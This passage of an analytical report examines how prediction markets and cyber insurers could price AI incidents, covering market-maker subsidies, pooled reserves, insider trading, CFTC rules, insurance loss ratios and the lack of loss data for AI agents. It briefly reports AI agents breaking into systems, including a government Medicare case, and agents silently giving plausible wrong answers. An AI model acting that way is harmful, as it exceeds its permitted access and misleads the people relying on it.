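The subsidy also does little for people who want protection. If the contract opened at 2 cents with the same b, the hospital's million contracts would cost $609,000, because its own buying would drive the price almost to $1. To lower that cost to $21,000, the sponsor would have to raise b to $10 million and accept a possible loss of $39 million.

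Exchanges can also pay professional traders to keep offers open. Kalshi has a market-maker programme and a separate scheme of liquidity incentives, according to *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026). Dalen uses simulated data to illustrate how such schemes could narrow the gap between buying and selling prices in normal trading, yet help slower traders least when news arrives. A simulation can't show how large this effect is on a real exchange, but the worry is plausible for AI incidents, since professionals are unlikely to want to keep selling at 2 cents once a rumour of a breach spreads.

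### The cost of waiting for the money

Even a trader who knows that the price is wrong may do better to leave it alone. Suppose the true chance of the incident is 1%, the contract runs for a year, and money earns 4% elsewhere. A seller at price p collects p, puts up the remaining 1 − p, and gains p − 0.01 on average. To match the 4%, the seller needs:

(p − 0.01) ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 0.04, so p ≥ 0.05 ÷ 1.04 = 0.048

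The seller has no reason to correct any price below about 4.8 cents. A buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale, and wouldn't pay more than about 0.96 cents for a contract worth 1 cent in a year. Between those two prices, a trader who knows the true probability has nothing to gain by trading. Even if every trader agreed that the chance was 1%, a price of 4 cents could last for about the first two months. After that, the wait would be short enough to make selling worthwhile. With six months left, the seller's threshold would be about 2.9 cents if the chance were still 1%. A sponsored market maker doesn't remove this problem, because traders who want to push its price down still have to buy No contracts and wait for their money.

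The rewritten example contract makes the wait longer because its panel may have to accept evidence until the end of 2028. Somebody who sells in January 2027 could wait two years. With the same 4% return available elsewhere, the threshold rises to about 8.5 cents. The long evidence period protects the contract from slow disclosure but makes the price less accurate in the meantime.

Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest. Kalshi began paying it on money in open positions in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding positions in selected long-running markets. Paying 3% on the seller's money would reduce the one-year threshold from 4.8 cents to about 2 cents, and paying 4% would reduce it to 1 cent.

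Exchanges could also let sellers deposit less. They have traditionally required both sides to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss, but Katten reports that the American regulator has approved at least one platform for margin trading, where traders deposit only a fraction. Margin works best when prices move gradually, because the exchange can demand more money as losses grow. A contract on a sudden breach could go from 2 cents to 90 within an hour. A seller who had deposited 10 cents would owe another 80 and might not have it. The exchange would therefore need either a large reserve of its own or deposits close to the full amount.

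### One reserve for many unlikely events

Li and colleagues propose a different way to reduce the money that sellers must set aside. Sellers of contracts on 100 unrelated, unlikely events each keep almost the full payout in reserve, even though the events almost certainly won't all happen. The proposed market maker backs all the contracts with one shared reserve, much as an insurer backs many policies with the same capital.

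The market maker applies two tests to every sale. The premiums it has collected must cover the average payout in the worst 10% of outcomes, and the premiums and the reserve together must cover the average payout in the worst 1%. The first test sets the price. The second limits how much the market maker can sell, and it refuses any order that would exceed that limit. If the payouts owed still exceed all its money, which should happen at most 1% of the time, everyone with a winning contract takes the same percentage cut.

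For a single contract with a 2% chance of paying $1, the market maker charges 20 cents, ten times the expected payout. That price is the average payout across the worst 10% of outcomes, which include the whole 2% in which the event happens. With 100 independent contracts of this kind, few are likely to pay at once, so the average price at full capacity falls to 4.7 cents. Each dollar of reserve then supports about $55 of possible payouts, compared with $1.02 when sellers have to cover every possible payout in full. A reserve of $100,000 would collect about $261,000 in premiums and pay out $111,000 on average. It would have about a 5% chance of losing some of its money and a 0.4% chance of running out.

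The pooled market maker was often a better deal than Polymarket for large orders. Li and colleagues gave it a hypothetical $100,000 reserve, half used, and one long shot from each of 311 events. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, it was cheaper or the only seller in 64% of markets for an order of 10,000 shares and in all of them for 100,000. A basket of 50,000 contracts also cost 54% less from the pooled market maker than from 100 separate markets run on Hanson's rule with the same total worst-case loss.

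The scheme depends on unlikely events not happening together, so Li and colleagues looked at 907 long shots that Polymarket had resolved between January 2024 and August 2026. The prices implied that about 21 would come true, and 14 did, a shortfall that could easily be luck. The 14 were not clustered in time. No month had more than chance would plausibly produce if the events were independent, and November 2024, which had the American election and 118 long shots, had none. When they replayed the market maker on these results month by month, it never lost money. When they grouped the results by quarter, it lost money once, in the third quarter of 2026, when four long shots came true against an expected 1.3, but it could still pay everyone in full.

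This is fairly good evidence for a mixture of sports, politics, culture and business. It says little about AI incidents, which could easily have a common cause. A flaw in one widely used model might trigger contracts on break-ins, outages and stolen data in the same week. The suggested series of contracts at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion would be worse still, since any incident that reached the highest threshold would trigger all three. The numbers from Li and colleagues show how quickly a small correlation matters, again for 100 contracts with a 2% chance each:

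| Correlation between any two events | Payouts each $1 of reserve can support | Chance of running out if the operator had assumed independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55.34 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | $27.00 | 3.4% |
| 0.10 | $6.01 | 9.9% |

An operator could add one AI contract to a pool of contracts on temperature records and election upsets at little risk. A pool devoted to AI incidents would probably need a reserve close to the total it could owe, and it would be most likely to cut payments after a widespread failure, when its customers would most need the money.

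The pooled market maker also doesn't improve the forecast, because it takes its probabilities from outside, usually from the mid price on the main exchange, and doesn't change them when informed people buy. Li and colleagues accept this and describe the pool as a backstop for liquidity. Somebody could manipulate a thin main market to get a better price from the pool, although averaging the price over time and pausing sales after sudden moves would make that harder. The pool never buys contracts back, so a customer who no longer wants protection has to find another buyer.

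### Traders who already know

OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare break-in at least six weeks before the public did. If there had been a sponsored market on AI break-ins at government agencies, with b = $100,000 and a price of 1%, someone on that team could have spent about $68,000 to push the price to 50% and made a profit of about $391,000 when the contract paid. That profit, which the sponsor would have paid, is a thousand times the average gain of the honest forecaster who moved the price from 1% to 2%.

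Some people would welcome that trade. *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps anyone who wants information, since it should only make prices more accurate. The column describes a Polymarket bet on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, where someone raised María Corina Machado's price from 4% to 73% twelve hours before the announcement, revealing the likely winner to anyone watching the market. The trader, who had apparently found an unpublished draft on the Nobel website, won about $70,000. For a break-in, a few weeks of warning could be much more valuable, because the potential victims could check their systems.

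The argument is strongest for a single trade. Over time, people who expect to lose to insiders will stop trading or demand better prices, and a market in AI incidents has few ordinary traders to begin with. A sponsor would lose money in a similar way. If the true chance is 2% and trading stays open until everyone knows the result, a sponsor with b = $100,000 will lose about $10,200 on average. Only $391 of that goes to the forecaster who moved the price from 1% to 2%, and the rest goes to whoever trades first on the outcome.

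Insider trading also doesn't necessarily make the price more accurate. Someone who knows about a breach can spread their purchases over weeks to keep the price low, and has a reason to keep quiet until they finish. An employee who has bet against an incident has an even stronger reason to keep quiet, because a contract with a deadline for evidence pays them if the company discloses after it. OpenAI took nearly a month to email the agency after documenting the Medicare case. Nobody has suggested that a bet contributed to that delay, but a market would give some of the people who handle such reports a reason to prolong it.

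American regulators have started to treat this as a crime. According to Katten, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, issued an advisory on the misuse of confidential information in February 2026 and brought its first insider case over event contracts in April. Some companies now list contracts that their staff may not trade, or require staff to ask before trading. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. These measures will be less useful on platforms where people trade through anonymous cryptocurrency wallets. *Mantic Monday* mentions a Polymarket trader who got 22 of 23 questions about Google searches right and made $1 million. The trader was almost certainly a Google insider, but nobody has a good way of finding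 out who.

### Traders who could cause the incident

A person who controls an event can also bet on it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people were betting on whether anyone would say them. He later called this trolling, and the market was worth only about $50,000. The edit to a map of Ukraine that decided the Myrnohrad contract was more serious, though it changed the evidence about the war rather than the war itself.

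For AI incidents, the fear is that somebody would cause real damage to collect on a contract. The rewritten example contract gives some protection because it doesn't pay if a person told the agent to break in. But careless supervision doesn't rule out payment, so an engineer could buy contracts and then leave a test environment connected to the internet. Proving that this was deliberate would be hard. The damage would still have to reach $1 billion, which no engineer could count on. A contract with a $10 million threshold, or none, would be much easier to trigger.

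Thin trading makes sabotage less profitable. Under the sponsored market maker, nobody could make more than about $460,000 from the example contract by causing the incident. A criminal who could do $1 billion of damage would probably make more by demanding a ransom or betting against the victim's shares, so this contract would add little to the existing temptation. This protection weakens as the market grows, because any improvement that lets a hospital buy a million contracts cheaply also lets a saboteur do so.

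Position limits involve the same conflict. If the exchange limited each person to 10,000 contracts, the most an insider or saboteur could make would fall to about $9,900. But the honest forecaster's average gain would also fall, from $391 to $95, and it would take eight such traders to bring the price to 2 cents. The exchange would also have to check identities carefully, since one person with 50 accounts could hold 500,000 contracts. A low limit still seems right for this contract, because trading profits wouldn't pay for much research even without a limit, and hedgers could apply for an exemption by showing that they had something to protect, as they do in other futures markets.

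Other precautions have smaller drawbacks. An exchange could bar developers' staff and their testing contractors from trading, hold large winnings until investigators have established the cause, and cancel the winnings of anyone who contributed to the incident. These measures would not stop a determined attacker with a foreign account, but they would deter the more likely offender, an employee who sees an easy profit.

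Public revulsion can close a market before anyone tests its safeguards. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design and which would have let people trade on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Sample screens on its website mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun. The organisers had planned stakes too small for a terrorist to earn much, but this did not prevent the cancellation. A contract on the cost of a software failure is less repellent than one on an assassination, but a contract that paid out after 100 deaths might not last any longer than the Policy Analysis Market did.

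### What American law allows

American exchanges may offer event contracts, but the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC ban any that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under federal or state law, if it decides that they are contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the agency wrote a rule that banned all five categories without defining them. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule didn't require the public-interest analysis that the Act calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute. In February 2026 the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have kept an outright ban.

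In March 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked the public how it should regulate prediction markets, and received about 3,500 comments. Eight senators wanted a complete ban on contracts about elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports. Susquehanna, a trading firm, wanted the CFTC to be able to ban particular contracts, without a blanket ban. The CFTC largely took Susquehanna's side in its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved a final rule on 4 December, which takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

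Under the new rule, a contract involves a forbidden activity only if an event in that activity determines the payout. In the June proposal's example, a contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would change that amount.

If a contract falls into one of the five categories, the CFTC decides whether it is against the public interest. It weighs benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and insider trading, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The agency must start its review within 10 days of the listing and finish within 90 days. In the June version, it could ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review but could not require it, and the contract could continue if the agency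 missed the deadline.

The example contract is a borderline case. Breaking into a computer is a crime, but the main federal hacking law applies to people who do it knowingly or intentionally, and the contract excludes incidents in which a person told the agent to break in. An exchange could argue that the contract pays out on an accident. The CFTC could reply that access without permission is unlawful whoever or whatever is responsible, and that many state laws are broader. Exchanges usually certify for themselves that a new contract is legal, but requesting approval in advance would be wiser here because it would settle the question before anyone had money at stake.

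The separate contract on criminals who use AI would be harder to justify. It plainly involves unlawful activity, and might also involve war if the attackers worked for a government, so its sponsor would have to win the argument about the public interest. The sponsor could argue that hospitals and insurers need the hedge and would learn something new from the price, but this is difficult to show for a market with so little trade. A contract that paid when a named AI service was down for more than 12 hours would avoid the public-interest question, much as the oil contract does. But it would cover both criminal attacks and ordinary faults, so its price would be less informative about either.

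The Act also poses a problem for developers that want to trade. One of its main definitions of a tradable event requires the event to be beyond the control of the parties to the contract. A developer might have the best reason to buy protection against break-ins by its own agents, but it would have trouble meeting that requirement.

The law remains unsettled despite the new rule. Before the final version appeared, Shaw (2026) argued in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that the agency was misreading the Act and giving up powers it should keep. Several states still want to regulate event contracts as gambling. In October the CFTC proposed a further rule asserting sole authority over these contracts (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*), but the lawsuits continue. An exchange that listed the example contract in January 2027 might have to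 defend it in a state court before the panel had anything to rule on.

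## How cyber insurers price security failures, and how well it has worked

Insurers have sold cover for computer break-ins since the late 1990s. They collected more than $16 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Insurers' record with human attackers is the best guide to how well anyone can price a security failure.

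### From the application form to the premium

A company that wants cyber cover fills in an application form. It gives its revenue and sector, says what has gone wrong before, and answers questions about its security, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity besides a password (multifactor authentication). Many insurers also scan the company from outside, using software that looks for unpatched programs and services left open to the internet. The underwriter then takes a base rate from a table and multiplies it by a series of factors. For a hospital group with $200 million in revenue, an invented calculation might look like this:

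- Base rate for its revenue, for a $1 million limit: $20,000
- Sector (hospitals are frequent targets): × 1.3 = $26,000
- Good security controls: × 0.85 = $22,100
- A $5 million limit instead of $1 million: × 2.8 = $61,880
- A higher deductible, the part of each loss the customer bears: × 0.9 = about $55,700

Five times the cover costs only 2.8 times as much because most claims are for less than a million. Policies exclude some causes of loss altogether. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) lists the common exclusions as war and hostile acts by states, failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables, and physical damage or injury. Many policies also restrict cover for income a customer loses when a supplier's systems fail.

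Good security saves this hospital group 15%, much less than the effect of its size. Real pricing was often cruder. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators (*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*). The sample was nearly two hundred policies, according to Weber (2018), *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT*. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2017) in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Others adjusted for revenue or assets, industry, limit and deductible, and only the more sophisticated insurers used the applicant's answers about security.

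Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims began to rise in 2019. The broker Marsh identified 12 security controls, and a company that lacked any of them was more likely to be refused cover. Insurers also capped cover for ransomware losses below the policy's overall limit. A company's security may therefore now affect whether it can get cover more than how much it pays.

Outsiders can see less of the pricing than they could when Romanosky and colleagues did their study. In general, only insurers that a state has licensed as "admitted" have to file their rates. These insurers' share of the premiums written by American companies fell from 73% in 2019 to 36% in 2025, on figures from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) and from Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. (The NAIC is the association of America's state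 insurance regulators.)

### Gaps in the data

The reliability of the base rate depends on the claims used to calculate it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that American companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other incidents, including ransomware and espionage. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches, the one kind of incident insurers could count. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, and in October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff expected the requirement to take effect in 2026.

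Insurers have since built up their own claims files, but each has data mainly on its own customers. The files may also omit which safeguards were in place, because the lawyers who oversee an investigation don't always want a written record that an opponent in court could obtain. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, have a broader view because they collect claims data from many companies. They took 50% to 65% of the world's cyber premiums in 2022. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on CyberAcuView, which pools cyber data for the industry.

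Old claims also become less useful as attackers change their methods. Among ransomware intrusions where the insurer At-Bay could identify the route, attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect from outside the office, in 38% of cases in 2023 and 73% in 2025. These figures come from Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Hinton cites an estimate that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours.

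Very large losses are the hardest for insurers to estimate. American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, enough to estimate the cost of an ordinary claim quite well. But attacks with insured losses of a billion dollars or more have been so rare that insurers have to rely on scenarios and catastrophe models. Most of these come from a few specialist firms, so several insurers may be making the same mistake.

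### Which controls predict claims

If insurers knew which security controls prevented claims, they could charge companies more for lacking them. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched security questionnaires from the firm's clients with American claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the study divided the probability of an incident among companies without the control by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

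The last two columns below show how far an insurer could vary its price if it used only that control and every claim cost the same:

| Control | Companies that have it | Ratio | Fair price with it | Fair price without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 15% below average | 4.7 times average |
| Central management of administrator rights | 35% | 2.92 | 56% below average | 30% above average |
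| Patching high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 47% below average | 15% above average |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 89% | 1.76 | 8% below average | 62% above average |

Hardening has the largest effect, but nearly all customers have it, so it is of little use for telling most of them apart. The ratio of 5.58 also depends on the 4% of customers without it. Fast patching would distinguish between customers better.

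Multifactor authentication, which insurers had considered one of the most important controls, had a ratio of only 1.44 even when companies used it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). These companies probably differed in other ways, perhaps because they were bigger targets, since the control itself could hardly have caused the extra incidents. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately, so all of the ratios may partly reflect such differences.

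The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re tested outside scans on a larger sample, combining its own claims data with scans of 62,000 organisations in 67 countries (Araullo, *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*). When its model used both the scans and company details such as size, the organisations it rated badly were 6.93 times as likely to have a claim (Carrier Management, 2024). Revenue was still the strongest single predictor, so insurers who priced mainly on revenue had some justification.

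Gallagher Re also tested the model on companies that were not in the data used to build it. An insurer that dropped the worst 20% of its customers would have cut its loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, by 16.35%. If the loss ratio had been 50% and the worst fifth had paid a fifth of the premiums, dropping them would have lowered the ratio to about 42%, which implies that their own ratio was about 83%. Each dollar of premium from them would therefore have cost about twice as much in claims as a dollar from the rest. Insurers could have known about this extra risk, but their premiums did not reflect it.

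*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed other studies of this kind and found that finding and closing systems exposed to the internet was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers for such weaknesses, but other insurers' claims data also support this finding. Attackers got in through remote access in 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, drawn from a record of more than 100,000 policy-years. That figure would be stronger evidence if we also knew what share of companies with remote access had no claim.

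Insurers have been slow to turn these findings into prices. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most still rely on questionnaires, partly because customers would go to a competitor if inspections were more intrusive. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, concluded in 2026 that insurers still struggle to distinguish precisely between customers' levels of risk.

### Premiums and losses since 2015

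American cyber premiums grew from $1.4 billion in 2015 to $3.4 billion in 2019, according to Agency Checklists (2022), and to $9.5 billion in 2025. Loss ratios in the years of the best-known incidents were as follows:

| Year | Main event | US premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks | $3.1 billion | 32.4% |
| 2020 | Ransomware surge | $4.1 billion | 66.9% (average of the 20 largest groups) |
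| 2024 | CrowdStrike outage | $9.1 billion | 48.7% |
| 2025 | Costlier claims from large companies | $9.5 billion | 53% |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives 40% to 60% as the usual target for an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims. A ratio above 90% leaves little to pay staff and brokers, which suggests that the insurer charged too little or had an unusually bad year.

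The ransomware surge is the clearest case of insurers getting the overall price wrong. Among the largest insurers, Chubb had a loss ratio of 77% in 2021 and AXA had one of 87%. Insurers responded by raising prices. According to the NAIC, the average premium per policy rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly. (The averages are low because most policies are small additions to other business insurance.) Loss ratios then averaged between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. Most cyber policies last a year, so insurers could correct their prices soon after the losses appeared.

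Trout attributes the surge to the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected systems, and treats insurers' failure to anticipate it as a failure to foresee a pandemic. This is only partly convincing, because Marsh McLennan dates the rise in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic, as do Schwarcz and Wolff. Even if Trout is right, insurers pricing AI incidents could face the same problem. More capable AI agents could change the pattern of attacks just as abruptly, and insurers would again learn of the change from their claims.

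American cyber insurance prices fell for eight quarters in a row through the first quarter of 2026, although the loss ratio had risen for two years. An analyst at the rating agency AM Best told Reinsurance News that the earlier surge in losses had raised prices immediately, whereas this time prices were falling faster. Chubb's figures for customers with revenue of $1 billion or more show why the loss ratio is rising. Their claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies in 2025, but the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost of claims per policy rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000.

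The loss ratio for 2025 may still rise. Lawsuits and other claims by third parties are up 30%, and these take longer to settle, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* forecasts that further price cuts will bring a period of losses, though it reports early signs that the cuts are slowing.

Individual insurers' results vary much more from year to year than the industry total. Starr's loss ratio fell from 96% in 2024 to under 4% in 2025, and better pricing is unlikely to explain the drop. A few large claims can determine an insurer's loss ratio for the year, so one good year is weak evidence that it prices risk well.

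### What the loss ratios leave out

Trout takes the record as evidence that insurers price catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in May 2017, cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion, yet the 2017 loss ratio was lower than in previous years. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in premiums. Even insurers that specialise in large and unusual risks mostly kept their loss ratios below 100% from 2015 to 2017, and those whose ratios went higher usually recovered within a year or two.

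The NotPetya figures don't fit this reading well. American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% on $3.1 billion of premiums in 2017, or about $1 billion of claims, and NotPetya alone cost three times that. Some of the difference is foreign business, but much of the loss fell on other kinds of insurance, such as the property policies behind Merck's $1.4 billion claim. Currat and colleagues observe that most losses from attacks under silent coverage have fallen on property policies that were not designed for them. Cyber insurers had a good year in 2017 partly because property insurers paid for a risk they had not priced.

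In 2020, hackers got into American government agencies and many companies through software made by SolarWinds. Trout notes that the attack mattered greatly to national security but was largely uninsured. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's cyber losses, but this figure is rough because estimates of those losses run from $1 trillion to over $10 trillion a year.

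Schwarcz and Wolff emphasise what insurers kept out of their policies and how little they knew about each customer. Trout largely concedes both points, accepting that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to the profits, and that a good total says little about the price for any one policyholder. An invented insurer shows how sound pricing in total can coexist with crude individual prices and missing catastrophes. It covers 1,000 hospitals of the same size for up to $5 million each, and charges each $100,000:

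- 800 careful hospitals, each with a 0.5% chance of a claim: 4 claims a year on average
- 200 careless hospitals, each with a 3% chance: 6 claims a year on average
- Claims: 10 × $5 million = $50 million
- Premiums: 1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million

The loss ratio is 50%, which matches the target. But careful and careless hospitals both pay $100,000, which is four times a careful hospital's expected claim of $25,000 and two-thirds of a careless one's $150,000. Suppose also that one loss in ten actually costs $100 million. The hospitals then lose an average of $145 million a year, of which the insurer pays $50 million. No premium reflects the other $95 million, which is most of the damage.

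The market's total premium, after subtracting insurers' costs and profit, is therefore a reasonable estimate of next year's ordinary claims, as long as attackers don't change their methods much. Premiums are a poor estimate of one company's risk. They contain almost no information about losses above the policy limits, though comparing an insurer's prices for different limits can provide a little more.

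Changes in premiums are even harder to interpret, because premiums depend on competition and the cost of reinsurance as well as on risk. Prices fell over the past two years even though attacks did not become less costly. The cuts continued after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. According to Hinton, the NAIC thinks that prices do not yet reflect this and other new threats.

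Claims payments are an imperfect measure too, because a falling loss ratio could mean fewer attacks or just more refused claims. In 2024 American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and paid 9,941. Many of the unpaid claims were probably precautionary reports or losses below the deductible, but some were disputed. CIO Dive reports that policyholders are recovering a smaller share of their breach costs, and that disputes are often about whether they had the security controls they had promised.

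### Estimates of a catastrophic loss

Since past claims say so little about the largest losses, insurers and governments have commissioned estimates. Those that Trout collected range from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion:

| What it measures | Where | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured losses, chosen scenarios | US | 2019 | $23.8 billion |
| Insured losses, once in 250 years | US | 2023 | $30 billion |
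| Insured losses, chosen scenarios | UK | 2022 | £29 billion |
| Insured losses, probability undefined | World | 2014 | £20 billion |
| Economic losses, once in 100 years | Financial sector worldwide | 2018 | $270–350 billion |
| Economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | US | 2015 | $1,024 billion |
| Economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | US | 2023 | $1,100 billion |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of loss. The two estimates of insured losses in the United States differ by about a quarter, and the two estimates of American economic losses over five years differ by less than a tenth. Both pairs of estimates could even describe the same disaster, since insurers would pay $30 billion if insurance covered 2.7% of a $1.1 trillion loss. Trout suggests that the estimates might differ by no more than a factor of ten if they all measured the same thing.

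That still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The British figure for insured losses is higher than either American figure, although Britain's economy is about an eighth of the size. Both estimates of economic losses come from Lloyd's, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate sources. Most of the figures are losses in a chosen scenario, with no estimate of how likely it is. An insurer can use such a figure to check whether it would survive the scenario, but it can't calculate a premium from it.

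The estimate of a $30 billion loss once in 250 years does include a probability, so it gives a rough idea of what American insurers should charge for it. The expected loss is $30 billion ÷ 250, or $120 million a year, which is 1.3% of the $9.5 billion in premiums they collected in 2025. If the true frequency were once in 25 years, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 13% of premiums. Insurers would then be badly undercharging, but their results would probably not have shown it yet, because there would be a 64% chance of no such event in the eleven years from 2015 to 2025.

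## Pricing a policy for an AI agent with little loss history

To price cover for an AI agent, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, how many agents are in use, and how much each loss costs. Most of these figures don't exist for AI agents, whereas cyber insurers have tens of thousands of claims a year to work from.

Incidents are difficult to count because an agent can fail without anyone noticing. Trout and colleagues point out that it may appear to work normally while giving plausible but wrong answers. Companies also settle many of the resulting lawsuits in private. Nobody has a reliable count of agents in use. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or what they use them for, according to a study by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Public databases rarely record what an incident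 cost. The known cases include failures that didn't involve a break-in, such as a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented and false statements in Google's AI search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued over the false statements after losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

Insurers' experience with ordinary cybersecurity may not help much in pricing these policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company offers underwriters evidence on AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard precautions against break-ins, such as multifactor authentication or patching, would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. But the incidents include harmful chatbot answers and biased decisions, which such precautions could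 not have prevented. The share of incidents where precautions would not have helped would probably be lower among AI security incidents alone.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety experts divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to do something similar for AI with public data from 2023 to 2025. They built an index of incidents and an index of usage, each starting at 1 in 2023, and divided the first by the second. The incident index is a simple average of four series:

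- Incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and press reports
- OpenAI's figures for complaints received under European law, content it acted on unprompted, and material it reported to an American child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and for material it reported to the same centre
- Lawsuits over generative AI, of which there were 173 in the three years

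The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. The exception used only the companies' own incident reports, which have large gaps in 2023.

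An insurer still couldn't offer an 80% discount on this evidence. Incidents nearly quadrupled in two years, so an insurer that charged every customer the same premium regardless of AI use might have had far more claims to pay for that premium. The ratio of incidents to usage also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The only comparison of the two at the same company uses OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages. Between 2024 and 2025, the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

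The index is biased in both directions. Journalists may stop reporting failures as they become routine, which makes AI look safer. AI looks more dangerous when companies search harder for misuse, because they find more of it, and their figures include harm they prevented. Google runs AI on every search, which inflates the amount of text processed, used here to measure usage. Trout and colleagues acknowledge all this and accept that three annual figures can't establish a trend. The index is also limited for pricing break-ins because it ends before the incidents of 2026 and consists mostly of other things, such as banned accounts and copyright lawsuits.

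### Why insurers can't just wait for claims

Suppose an insurer covers 100 similar agents for three years and receives no claims. It now has 300 policy-years of experience, but it still knows little about the risk:

- If the true chance of a claim is 1% a year, the probability of no claims is 0.99^300 = 5%
- If the true chance is 0.2% a year, the probability of no claims is 0.998^300 = 55%

The insurer would be very lucky to see no claims in the first case and slightly lucky in the second, but it couldn't rule out either, and the fair price in the first case is five times that in the second. By a common rule of thumb, after n policy-years without a claim, the annual chance of one could still be as high as 3/n.

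More years of loss data would help if the agents stayed the same, but they are changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the longest tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time. The paper, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate it grows tenfold during a one-year policy and about a thousandfold during the three years in the example.

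The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The task lengths are less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

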